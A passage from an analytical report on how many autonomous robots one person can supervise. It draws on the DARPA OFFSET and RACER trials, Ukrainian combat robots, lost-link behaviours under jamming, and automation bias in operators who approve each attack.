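| 11th, 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 5 of 574 (0.9%) |
| 11th, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 11th, 16:30 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0 of 401 |
| 11th, 18:00 | 1 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0 of 234 |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 35 of 1,076 (3.3%) |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 25 of 1,123 (2.2%) |
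| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 93 | Unclear | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118, then 0, then 81 | 0, then 30, then 125, then 30 | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 of 757 |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 25 of 1,094 (2.3%) |
| 18th, 13:30 | Both; estimates for 1 only | 140 | 50 | 0 of 1,046 |

Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, with no physical robots. According to the table, two of the other eight shifts had more than 100 physical vehicles, but in neither did one person supervise 100 working robots. On 17 November, the network failures kept almost all of the 118 vehicles on the ground, and the team later restarted with 81. On the afternoon of 18 November, two commanders shared the swarm.

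The nearest example is from 16 November, when the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles during the visit, many more than once. After the team added 30 virtual vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. At least 12 of those must have been virtual, since the team had only 91 physical ones. The total counts every vehicle used, and fewer were moving at any one moment.

The virtual vehicles matter more than the difference between 91 and 100 robots, because they were easier to supervise in some ways. They carried out their orders automatically and could not get blocked, whereas physical vehicles sometimes failed to start. But mixing the two created extra work. Commander 1 recalled having to pick out only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

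The table also shows little sign that more robots meant more overload. On the afternoon of 11 November, commander 1 was overloaded in 0.9% of the estimates with 80 virtual vehicles, and in 9.5% two hours later with 26. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the number of robots may affect the commander less than researchers had thought. According to the magazine, commanders most often became overloaded when they had to create several new plays or inspect the launch area for available vehicles.

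This fits the calculation for group orders, in which the operator's work depends on the number of plays and the number of vehicles needing individual attention. The commanders said much the same. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when the automatic choice of vehicles became unreliable and every order required selecting them by hand. Both commanders also found answering colleagues tiring because it meant shifting their attention out of the virtual town and back. But data from twelve shifts, with different missions and two commanders, aren't enough to separate the effect of fleet size from the effects of everything else that changed.

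### What the workload figures leave out

The most serious gap in the workload estimate is vision. The commander mostly looked at a crowded virtual map, and Adams and her colleagues expected sight to be a main source of workload. They could not measure it because the headset had no eye tracker and theirs did not fit underneath. Instead they used a constant average from a model of a different job, in which one person supervised a single drone, so a sudden increase in visual workload could not raise the total. The researchers defend the average by arguing that all kinds of workload are unlikely to peak together, which is reasonable for a total over a whole shift but less so for a five-second peak.

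Other parts of the estimate were also incomplete. The noise meter worked in only five shifts, and only 22% of its readings from those shifts were usable. The team filled the gaps with random values drawn from a bell curve fitted to the usable readings. Speech data were missing for several shifts, so the team again used values from the model. The software that interpreted the signals had been trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft, and the overload threshold of 60 came from that same earlier work.

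Other errors made the estimates too high. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the software partly counted as physical effort. At the start of the visitors' shift, it estimated commander 2's physical workload at 61, although the researchers knew the commander was not moving enough to justify that figure. Some of the 377 overload estimates may therefore reflect nervousness about the audience.

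The software's estimates don't match the commanders' own accounts well. The commanders rated their workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 on a 100-point scale, and the software's estimates averaged 47. Commander 2 accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates but did not remember being too overloaded to perform well, while Commander 1, who accounted for the other 114, recalled feeling "red lined". It's hard to tell whether the accounts or the estimates are more accurate, since people are also unreliable judges of their own workload.

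Even a perfect measure of workload would not show how well someone supervises. The study doesn't report how many faults or warnings the commanders missed, or how long they took to respond. Commander 1 said, "We were flying blind," describing a period when the vehicles' positions reached the map at least half a minute late and the commanders kept sending orders anyway. A person with a normal workload can still send orders without knowing where the vehicles currently are. The five-country AIM trial of 2018 was more informative about how well people supervised because the team timed responses and counted completed tasks.

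Recognising objects was also easier for the commanders than it would be for an armed team, because the robots' cameras only had to read printed tags. Adams and her colleagues write that false detections, or a confidence score for each object, might increase the workload, and that even a few live video feeds probably would. Someone who had to judge camera images before approving attacks would have that work in addition to everything the study measured.

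### When the number of drones changes

A swarm rarely stays the same size. On 16 November, mock hazards disabled many vehicles within minutes, people revived them later, and the virtual vehicles joined after the visit. In the fan-out formula, the operator's work falls as soon as a vehicle leaves, and Hunt and colleagues tested whether people experience that immediate drop.

Researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw between 4 and 20 drones per clip, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

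After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to rate a clip at least as hard as one with the same number of drones and no change before it. After a small rise, they tended to rate it no harder. Their effort seemed to lag behind the number of drones on the screen. After changes of eight or more drones, the ratings no longer differed, but people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

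Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset, in which a big change jolts people out of their previous state. The ratings fit the hypothesis in their abstract, that large enough changes will cause a reset. But in the introduction they predict that larger jumps will move workload further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. They also suggest that designers might use large changes to clear leftover workload. That seems risky when drones are being added, since participants described feeling panicked and their accuracy fell.

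The task was also very different from commanding a swarm. The viewers gave no orders, and the researchers note that software could usually report a missing drone. Seven seconds is too short for fatigue to build up, and a person guessing at random would name the right colour a quarter of the time. The study is useful mainly as a warning that an operator who has just lost a few drones may not be ready for new work straight away.

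*Robots in Crisis and Disaster Management*, a 2026 review, found that evaluations of virtual reality, gestures and shared control usually relied on small samples or simplified tasks. It recommends longer studies with real responders and commanders that measure missed events and how well people take over control.

### The crew behind the single commander

Adams and her colleagues call the swarm commander the only human responsible for deploying the swarm. This is true of the orders sent through the interface, but many other people kept the swarm running. The paper doesn't give a headcount, and one person may have done several of these jobs:

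- a second commander, who often helped lay out and prepare the vehicles when off shift
- someone in another part of the command building who set up the dispatcher
- a colleague who told the commander which mission plan and plays to use
- safety spotters, who watched the vehicles in the field
- people who changed the drones' batteries
- someone who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the mock hazards had disabled
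- the experimenter, who passed on radio messages to and from the commander

The colleague who chose plays matters most for the claim about one person supervising the swarm. If someone else decides that the swarm should survey a particular building, the commander has less to think about and the measured workload will be lower. The experimenter had a similar effect by handling some of the commander's communication while collecting data.

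Changing batteries probably took the most labour. The drones could fly for 10 to 20 minutes. If a battery lasts 15 minutes and a person can replace it in one, the fan-out formula gives 16 drones per person, so keeping 80 drones in the air would take five people just to change batteries. The real crew usually worked in batches after many drones had landed, which was safer but left those drones out of action. Automatic charging could remove the need to change batteries by hand. The job of reviving disabled drones existed only because of the exercise's rules, and a real unit would have to repair or replace its losses.

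Crew size also affects who is available to help when the commander is overloaded. In the last shift, when two commanders shared the work, commander 1 had no overload estimates. Commander 1 felt that sharing had reduced the workload, but commander 2, who was also responsible for starting the mission plan, felt that it had increased the workload, partly because of the extra talking. The team recorded no workload data for commander 2 in that shift, so the overload result covers only commander 1.

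### Five people for one armed robot

Army teams with armed ground robots have used far more people per vehicle. In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines tried the Robotic Wingman at Fort Benning in Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of five who rode in one Humvee and controlled a second Humvee, which was armed and uncrewed.

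One person drove the crewed vehicle and another operated its long-range sensor. A third controlled the robot's movement, sometimes by hand and sometimes by setting waypoints or areas to avoid. A fourth was the robot's gunner, and the vehicle commander authorised each engagement. The robot's software could detect possible targets within the weapon's field of view, follow a target that a person had selected and keep the weapon aimed at it, but the gunner pulled the trigger.

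The five-to-one ratio overstates how many people the robot needed, because the crewed vehicle would need a driver and probably a commander anyway. The robot took the full attention of two people, the operator and the gunner, and part of the commander's. A gunner who has to watch the weapon's camera continuously has a neglect time of zero, and so a fan-out of one. Better driving software could let one operator move several robots, but it would not reduce the number of gunners unless they could safely stop watching between engagements.

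These crews were also the first service members to use the system. They had a day of classroom and simulator training, and an engineer filled the driver's seat in both crews. An experienced crew might manage with fewer people, but Schaefer and colleagues did not compare crews of different sizes. They designed the trial to collect feedback on training, controls and displays.

More recent evidence comes from an Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026, which Military Times summarises. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, operating a mixed team against a human-controlled enemy force. They had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft based on the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme. They also shared "launched effects", small drones that a vehicle or aircraft releases during a mission. The soldiers quickly developed ways of coordinating,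 and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

This is encouraging for a crew of thirteen, but it is weak evidence that one person can supervise many robots. Military Times doesn't say how many drones were launched or how the soldiers divided the work. Even with 20 drones, there would have been fewer than two uncrewed ground vehicles and drones combined per soldier. Some soldiers presumably also had to operate the crewed vehicle and the aircraft.

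The stable ratings could also have several causes. The software may have handled the extra work, or the soldiers may have become better at the job over the two weeks as the missions became harder. The soldiers may also have paid less attention to some of the vehicles, just as AIM's operators coped partly by dropping less important tasks. In that case, their workload would have stayed the same while their supervision got worse.

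The number of robots one person can supervise affects how many an army can use. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired Army leaders whose analysis Military Times discusses, imagine soldiers moving from operating single machines to commanding whole autonomous formations. They think a brigade can't expand its use of robots if a soldier must continuously control each vehicle. The Wingman trial used an operator and a gunner for each vehicle. At that ratio, 50 armed robots would need 100 soldiers, not counting those who repair, refuel and reload them.

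## What happens when the terrain, the software or the radio link fails?

One person can supervise many robots only while most of them need no help. In the demonstrations, robots needed help because they got in one another's way, lost radio contact, misjudged the terrain or misinterpreted camera images. Satellite positioning errors made several of these problems worse. Researchers have published detailed figures on congestion among the robots but very few on the other failures.

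### Traffic jams at launch

DARPA gave the OFFSET teams little room to launch from so that they would have to work out how to get a large swarm moving. Before the final exercise, Brown and Adams found that the 240 vehicles then planned for the CCAST swarm would not fit in the launch area expected at Fort Campbell. The team's rules required at least 2 metres between drones and 6 metres between ground robots, which left room for only 192 drones and 14 ground robots. Even these distances were optimistic, because satellite positioning errors of up to 5 metres meant that two drones could collide while their reported positions were a safe distance apart.

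A vehicle counted as blocked when it could not find a clear path. Its software started planning again after ten seconds, and a blocked drone had to hover in the meantime, which drained its battery. On 16 November 2021, the day of the official visit, Brown and Adams recorded 241 blockages of a minute or less in the first hour, 195 of which lasted under 30 seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute, though the commander cleared some of them manually.

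The number of blockages was a poor measure of congestion. In 800 simulated launches at Fort Campbell, drones parked 2 metres apart had the fewest blockages but spent the most time blocked. Many were stuck above the launch area and never reached places where they might have been blocked again. Parking the drones 4 or 5 metres apart reduced the total delay. Launching them in two or three waves usually reduced it too, but with more waves the delay sometimes rose again.

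A simulation of the 16 November mission matched the timing and length of the real traffic jams among the drones well, but not their locations. At one heavily defended building, the simulated drones crowded together, while the real ones didn't, because mock hazards had disabled them first. The congestion figures alone would have made the real mission seem to be going better there than the simulated one.

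### Lost contact and wrong positions

CCAST's vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the LTE base station, so they lost contact behind some buildings and whenever they went indoors. The designers had planned for this, and a robot could explore a building's interior without a connection. A network fault was much worse because it affected every vehicle at once.

Adams and colleagues report that network faults disrupted the first hour and a half of the shift on 17 November. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. The software that drew the commander's map also crashed. The team then switched to simulated vehicles, but these did not report the objects they were supposed to find, so the team shut down the whole system and restarted it.

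The next afternoon, the team had to reset the network three times in about half an hour. Later in the same shift, one of the two commanders ordered five drones to neutralise a fortified target that several vehicles had to reach simultaneously, but only one drone took off. Nobody was jamming the network on either day, or the radio links that failed during preparations for the European trial in Norway.

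Positioning errors caused less dramatic failures. To neutralise a hazard, a robot had to get close enough for a short-range radio exchange before the hazard disabled it. One commander described placing waypoints within two feet (60 centimetres) of an object's reported position, far closer than satellite positioning could guarantee. The object's position was also uncertain, because it came from another robot's camera and satellite receiver. The route planner might discard one of two waypoints placed too close together, and it sometimes sent a robot around the edge of the town to reach a nearby point.

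### Miles driven and interventions not counted

RACER's vehicles faced a different problem, since the ground itself could stop or wreck them. DARPA has published distances and speeds for three of the programme's eight experiments:

| Experiment | Runs | Length of each run | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: California desert, spring 2022 | More than 40 | About 2 miles | About 80 miles | Just under 20 mph |
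| 3: California desert, March 2023 | More than 55 | About 4 to 11 miles | 246 miles | About 25 mph |
| 4: Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 | 3 to 10 miles | More than 150 miles | 30 mph |

DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) reports that the hardest part of the first experiment was recognising and avoiding obstacles at speed. The software had to distinguish rocks and ditches that could wreck the vehicle from bushes it could drive through. By the third experiment, the vehicles drove with nobody inside, although a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) gives a total of 24.6 hours on the course. The average speed was 10 mph. In Texas, the teams had never seen the terrain and had no practice runs. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic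 Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the vehicles performed as well at night as by day.

These are impressive distances for off-road driving, but none of the three accounts reports how often a person had to intervene, even though DARPA presents fewer interventions as both an achievement of the third experiment and a goal for the next phase. In its account of the programme's end, DARPA writes that in late 2025 the vehicles showed they could cross complex terrain "without human intervention", which could describe every run or only the best ones.

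Even if the vehicles had driven all 246 miles of the third experiment without help, their true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 82 miles, by the same 3/n rule that applies to testing detection models. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, wants robots to replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. At one intervention every 82 miles, a robot would have about an 11% chance of needing help on a 15-kilometre drive out, with no safety operator following it.

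An intervention rate also depends on what testers count as an intervention. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) counts one when the safety operator has to stop or swerve because the software made a poor or dangerous decision. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), the operator drove the vehicle past the place where it had gone wrong and then let it continue, so it could finish a course after several mistakes. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), the safety driver could intervene only by taking full control, which ended the trial. The same drive could therefore count as a success with two interventions under one method and a failure under another.

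### False ditches and missed targets

Driving software can miss a real ditch, which may wreck the vehicle, or detect one that isn't there, which makes the vehicle slow down for no reason. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* gives 1 to 3 metres a second as a safe speed for crossing a ditch, compared with 7 to 10 metres a second for normal driving. A false detection therefore delays the vehicle and, near an enemy, leaves it moving slowly in the open. Engineers can adjust the software to reduce false detections, but then it will miss more real ditches.

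Speed makes both mistakes more likely. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) describes the driving software of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the RACER teams, as unreliable where the vehicle's laser scanner returned few points, particularly at long range and high speed. The software also took half a second to turn sensor data into a map of where the vehicle could drive. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels almost 7 metres in that time.

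The same trade-off applies to finding targets, and false alarms become a bigger problem when real targets are rare. Suppose a team looks at 200 vehicles, two of which belong to the enemy. Its software correctly flags an enemy vehicle 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The software will raise about 12 alarms, only about two of them correct, and has a 19% chance of missing at least one enemy vehicle.

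OFFSET can't show how often this would happen, because its robots only had to read printed tags. In the flights by Cladera's group, which used real objects, about one detection in six was false.

### Six steps at 95%

A mission can fail even if every part of it usually works. Suppose that a robot team has to complete six steps:

1. The operator's order reaches the robot.
2. The robot drives to the right place.
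3. It reports its position correctly.
4. Its software detects the target.
5. The picture reaches the operator.
6. The weapon hits what the operator approved.

If each of the six steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). For the sequence to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time, and proving that would take roughly 350 trials of each step without a failure. The demonstration at Fort Knox ran a sequence of this kind in front of visitors, and a single success there would be unsurprising whether the true success rate was 74% or 99%.

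In practice, failures are rarely independent. A steep hill can weaken the radio link and block satellite signals at the same time. If a mission has six steps that each work 95% of the time, 74% of missions succeed when failures are independent, 95% when all the failures happen on the same missions, and 70% when no two do. Shared causes may therefore raise the average above 74%, but they make backups less useful. If two teams fail independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one succeeds, but if both use the same software and drive behind the same hill, sending the second may add almost nothing.

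The operator can repair some of these failures. If the operator notices and fixes half of them, each step works 97.5% of the time and the mission succeeds 86% of the time. This assumes the operator knows that something has gone wrong. When a robot reports the wrong position, the remaining steps can appear to work, and the team may attack the wrong building without any warning on the screen.

### Heat, hills and jammers in the Mojave

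Soldiers encountered several of these failures together in July 2026, when more than 8,500 members of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division fought a mock enemy for ten days at Fort Irwin. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* describes how scouts and infantry there used small drones, most of them with a person at the controls.

Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for its explosive Bolt-M drone, but one infantryman, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, had flown it less than half that far. This was partly because the drones shared the sky with other aircraft and soldiers chose shorter flights to get more practice. Ridges also cut the radio links. Some drones overheated, and Bennett had to keep the Bolt-M moving because it got too hot if it hovered for long. When the mock enemy used jammers, the video became unreliable until the soldiers flew the drones higher.

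One scout team sometimes carried its antenna up a hill to regain a lost connection, which could reveal the team's position. Its pilot admitted that this "might not be the smartest thing". Another soldier reported a 30-second delay when using a Rogue 1 drone. Teledyne, the drone's manufacturer, called the delay "suspect". The division had kept contractors out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. This made the test more realistic, but it also made it harder for the companies to tell whether a fault came from the drone or from a soldier with little training.

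### What a robot does when nobody can reach it

Some of the drones at Fort Irwin flew back automatically when they lost their connection. This is one of four basic lost-link behaviours, and engineers or operators must choose among them before the mission. The table applies all four to the hypothetical patrol from the start of the report, in which two drones and two ground robots, one of them armed, check a farm two kilometres from their operator.

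| Lost-link behaviour | Cost to the mission | Effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The search halts, and the enemy may find the robot | The robot does nothing new, but the operator can't see it or move it |
| Return | The search remains unfinished, and the robot may lead the enemy to its operator | The operator regains control if the robot gets back into radio range |
| Continue the task | The search may succeed, but the report arrives late | The operator can't correct or cancel the search |
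| Continue with authority to attack | The attack may succeed despite the lost link | The operator can't refuse or call off an attack; only limits set in advance still apply |

When something fails, stopping is usually the safest choice for a gun but is less satisfactory for a whole vehicle. A ground robot that loses its link behind a hill and stops there can't receive an order to restart, and it may be blocking the road that the trucks need. A drone that hovers will soon run out of power, and at Fort Irwin it might have overheated first. If it lands, someone has to collect it.

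Returning works when the hill blocks the signal, because the robot can retrace its route until the signal comes back. But the enemy can exploit this by switching on a jammer whenever the robots approach the farm, which will send them home each time. Jammers also often disrupt satellite navigation along with the control link, so a robot that can navigate only by satellite may be unable to return even though it is programmed to.

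If the robots continue the search without contact, the mission is much harder to disrupt. This weakens human oversight less than it might seem, provided the task is harmless and has clear limits. CCAST's robots have already explored buildings while out of contact. On the patrol, a ground robot could photograph the farm and bring the pictures back. The operator could not stop it if a family came out to meet it, so the engineers would have to decide beforehand how close it could go to people and how fast.

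On the patrol, a lost link normally prevents the armed robot from firing. If the robot were allowed to attack anyway, losing the link would take the human out of the loop, and an enemy could cause that by switching on a jammer. It would then be accurate to call the robot "human-in-the-loop" only for missions on which its radio worked.

These behaviours can apply to only part of a vehicle. An armed robot could lock its gun as soon as the link fails but still drive home by itself. It could also wait five minutes before returning, or continue only inside an area the operator had marked. The most important setting for oversight is what the weapon does when the link fails, and the public accounts of Fort Knox and the Grafenwöhr drone attack do not describe it.

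### Why jamming moves the human decision earlier

If a robot needs human approval to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by blocking the approval message, without destroying the robot. This tempts armies to build weapons that get approval earlier or don't need it, especially if their opponents have already done so.

One option is to protect the link. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without a radio signal to jam. The pilot keeps control until impact unless the cable snags or breaks, but the spool adds weight and limits the range. A second drone can relay the signal over a hill, but then the team has to keep another machine in the air. Flying higher, as the soldiers did at Fort Irwin, restores the signal but makes the drone easier to see.

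The other option is to have onboard software do more of the work. In a common form of automatic guidance, the pilot selects a target on the video, and software then steers the drone for the last part of the flight, where hills and trees often block the signal. If the drone is 500 metres from the target when the pilot selects it and flies at 20 metres a second, the last human decision comes 25 seconds before impact. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 35 metres in that time, enough to reach the target from a nearby house.

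If the enemy's jammers reach further, the pilot has to select the target from further away, when it is smaller on the screen. Beyond a certain distance, the drone needs its instructions before launch. If an operator approves coordinates ten minutes before impact, the scene may have changed completely by the time the weapon hits, since a pedestrian could walk more than 800 metres in that time. An operator who approves a type of vehicle within a given area may never see the target at all. In each case a person has authorised the attack, but with less information about what the weapon will hit.

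Jamming does not make this shift inevitable, because autonomous driving can help preserve human approval. A robot that steers itself doesn't need constant video. It could drive out of contact, find a possible target, then move to a place with a signal and send one picture. A compressed picture of 20 kilobytes contains less data than a tenth of a second of video at two megabits a second, and the operator's answer is smaller still. Short messages like these are easier to get past a jammer than a continuous video feed. The cropped images at Fort Knox could suit such an arrangement.

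Requiring a robot that has lost its radio link to find a signal and wait for a human's answer delays its attack. A parked rocket launcher might still be there when the answer arrives, but an incoming drone would not. The case for removing the human decision is therefore much stronger for defence against fast-moving drones than for attacks on parked vehicles or people. A designer who cites jamming as the reason to let a robot attack people on its own would also have to explain why waiting for approval, or returning without attacking, was unacceptable.

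### Robots in combat in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested mixed teams of robots against an enemy that jams, moves and shoots back. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones and without infantry. Its spokesman said that dozens of machines took part, including robots with machine guns and others that laid or cleared mines. The brigade called the attack a success, but it was describing its own operation, and an army at war has good reasons to publicise successes and hide failures.

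In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade claimed that drones and explosive-carrying ground robots had forced Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region to surrender. By the brigade's account, one robot blew up at the entrance to their position. As a second approached, the soldiers held up a handwritten sign to say they wanted to surrender. A drone then led them to the Ukrainian lines.

Both attacks are evidence that robots can sometimes replace soldiers in an assault, but they are much weaker evidence for shared autonomy, because a person can still be steering every machine in an assault without infantry. Most ground robots in Ukraine are still teleoperated. The ground robot's operator often relies on a drone crew overhead, because vegetation easily blocks the view of a camera close to the ground. Such a team needs more than one person per ground robot, so it protects soldiers but does not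 reduce the number of operators as OFFSET intended.

Because the robot was teleoperated, somebody watching the video could read the surrender sign and hold back the second explosion. If the robot had lost its link and carried on with authority to attack, its software would have had to recognise the surrender from handwriting, or from the behaviour of frightened people in a ruined position. An order to attack given ten minutes earlier would have been out of date once the soldiers raised the sign.

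Assaults are a small part of the ground robots' work. They also carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, because drones have made the last few kilometres of road very dangerous for people and trucks. The robot doesn't have to choose a target for these jobs, but it still has to reach its destination. If it stops in a crater while carrying supplies, the unit loses the robot and its load. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, the soldier is stranded in view of enemy drones, and anyone who goes to help may be attacked too.

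A useful success rate for supply runs would give the share of loads that arrived and the share of robots that returned. The published results of the European trials near Rome include 333 completed missions but not the number attempted, and the Ukrainian brigades' accounts of their assaults also omit the number attempted. Neither source is enough to calculate how many robots an army would have to buy to keep one position supplied for a month.

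Ukraine is an imperfect guide to how other armies would use these machines. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian troops hold fixed positions, know roughly where the enemy is and don't have to carry their drones very far. The American scouts at Fort Irwin expected to keep moving. On their first day they tried to take one drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, but ended up carrying two batteries. To carry the rest, a ground robot would have to be able to climb the hill.

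### What the demonstrations provided

Several conditions helped the robots in the American demonstrations, and a unit in combat can't count on any of them:

- **Predictable enemies.** OFFSET's mock enemies were mostly printed tags fixed to walls and boxes. Some could disable a robot, but they could not chase it or set an ambush after watching where the first drones went. People moved and altered some tags between missions.
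- **Targets made for cameras.** A tag looks the same to every robot and has one correct meaning. A rocket launcher under a net may look like a farm trailer, and its crew will try to make it look like one.
- **People on the range.** CCAST had its spotters and battery crew, and RACER had its safety operator in a chase vehicle. In combat, these people would need protection.
- **A network and time to repair it.** The OFFSET team had its own base station and no enemy jamming, yet still had to restart the system repeatedly. On a training range, an hour and a half of network trouble meant a bad shift. In an attack, the enemy would have had that time to find the launch area.

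Hazards in the OFFSET exercises disabled vehicles so quickly on 16 November that many never got far into the town, and the drones had to contend with wind and power lines. But the organisers controlled the difficulty and could make a failure harmless, which is a sensible way to develop new technology.

Later trials removed some of this help. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent RACER vehicles on long scouting missions during a mock battle in California, against troops who could react to them. One sergeant told DARPA that the system was "working very well for what we need it to". DARPA doesn't say how many missions the vehicles attempted, whether the other side found them, or how often they got stuck. In the TORVICE trial, the AUKUS partners deliberately attacked the vehicles' radio links, but they have not published how many links failed or what the vehicles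 did when that happened.

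## Is approving each attack enough to count as human control?

At Fort Knox, the robots searched for targets by themselves, and an operator decided from a cropped image of each detection whether to attack. OKDiario reports that Jason Gregory, the DARPA adviser, described this as a controlled engagement. The reasoning is that if no weapon fires until a person approves, a person controls every use of force.

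An approval rule guarantees that no attack happens if the operator does nothing, which is valuable. But an operator can approve every attack without assessing any of them. An army can adopt the rule without providing what operators need for approval to amount to control: enough information to judge the target, enough time to use it, the competence to judge correctly and a real option to refuse.

### What a cropped image leaves out

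Cropping makes a distant object large enough to recognise, but it also removes the surroundings. An operator looking at a crop of a truck under a net may be able to tell that it is a rocket launcher, but not that it is parked beside a school or that a family is sheltering behind it. Either fact could make the attack wrong even if the operator identifies the truck correctly. A single image also captures only one moment, so it can't show that a man with what looks like a rifle has been digging for the last ten minutes.

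Besides the cropped image, the operators at Fort Knox could follow the vehicles' movements and communications from their control room. The problem would be smaller if they could also open the full picture or send a drone for a second look. OKDiario and Tom's Hardware report that the lead vehicle's drone could have flown closer for a better view, but neither mentions a way to open the full picture.

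An operator cannot learn from an image, cropped or full, how often the software is wrong, because that depends on the software and on how many harmless objects it has scanned.

### How false alerts become approved attacks

These numbers are invented for illustration. Software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects. The operator accepts 95% of the true alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones in one case and 50% in another.

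| | Targets | Other objects | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 20 | 980 | – |
| Software flags | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Operator approves, rejecting 80% of false alerts | 17.1 | 9.8 | 36% |
| Operator approves, rejecting 50% of false alerts | 17.1 | 24.5 | 59% |

A robot that attacked everything it flagged would be wrong 73% of the time, so the operator makes a big difference. Even so, more than a third of the careful operator's approvals are mistakes, as are most of the less careful operator's. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every attack. For only 5% of approvals to be mistakes, the operator would have to reject about 98% of the false alerts.

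If 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets instead of 20, the careful operator using the same software would be wrong in only about 4% of approvals. An operator who does well on a range full of mock enemy vehicles may therefore do badly in a district where almost every vehicle belongs to a civilian.

The assumption that operators would reject 80% of false alerts may also be optimistic. Software tends to flag harmless objects that look like targets, so the operator has to judge many of the hardest cases. But it also sometimes flags a shadow or a bush that a person would dismiss immediately. Only a test with the actual software and operators could establish the rate.

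If better software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless objects instead of 5%, the share of the careful operator's approvals that were wrong would fall from 36% to about 10%. But people may check good software less carefully. Lyell and Coiera reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. If the operator of the improved software rejected only half of the false alerts, 22% of approvals would be wrong, which is still better than 36% but loses nearly half of the possible improvement.

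### People who follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that it erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology rather than in how people use it. The example above doesn't support such a sharp division. In it, raising the operator's rejection rate from 80% to 95% would cut the share of mistakes to about 13%, about the same improvement as better software would bring.

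Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A wider picture on the operator's screen could correct the weak form if the operator looked at it, but would do little about the strong form.

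Jovchevski and colleagues take their military example from the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Mosier and colleagues (1992) simulated an engine fire. When an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

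Experiments on decisions to attack have found very different rates. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone-strike task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants confirmed or changed their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

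The robot's opinions were random, though participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. A machine that only displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanlike robot (65% versus 68%), so a plain military display might not avoid the problem.

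The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not design the task to resemble military procedure. Participants also could not check their answers once the symbol had disappeared. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when the person had access to contrary evidence, so these reversals may not qualify. The reversals are better evidence of what people do when an image doesn't show enough to answer the question, as with a blurred crop of something under a net.

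### Does training reduce the bias?

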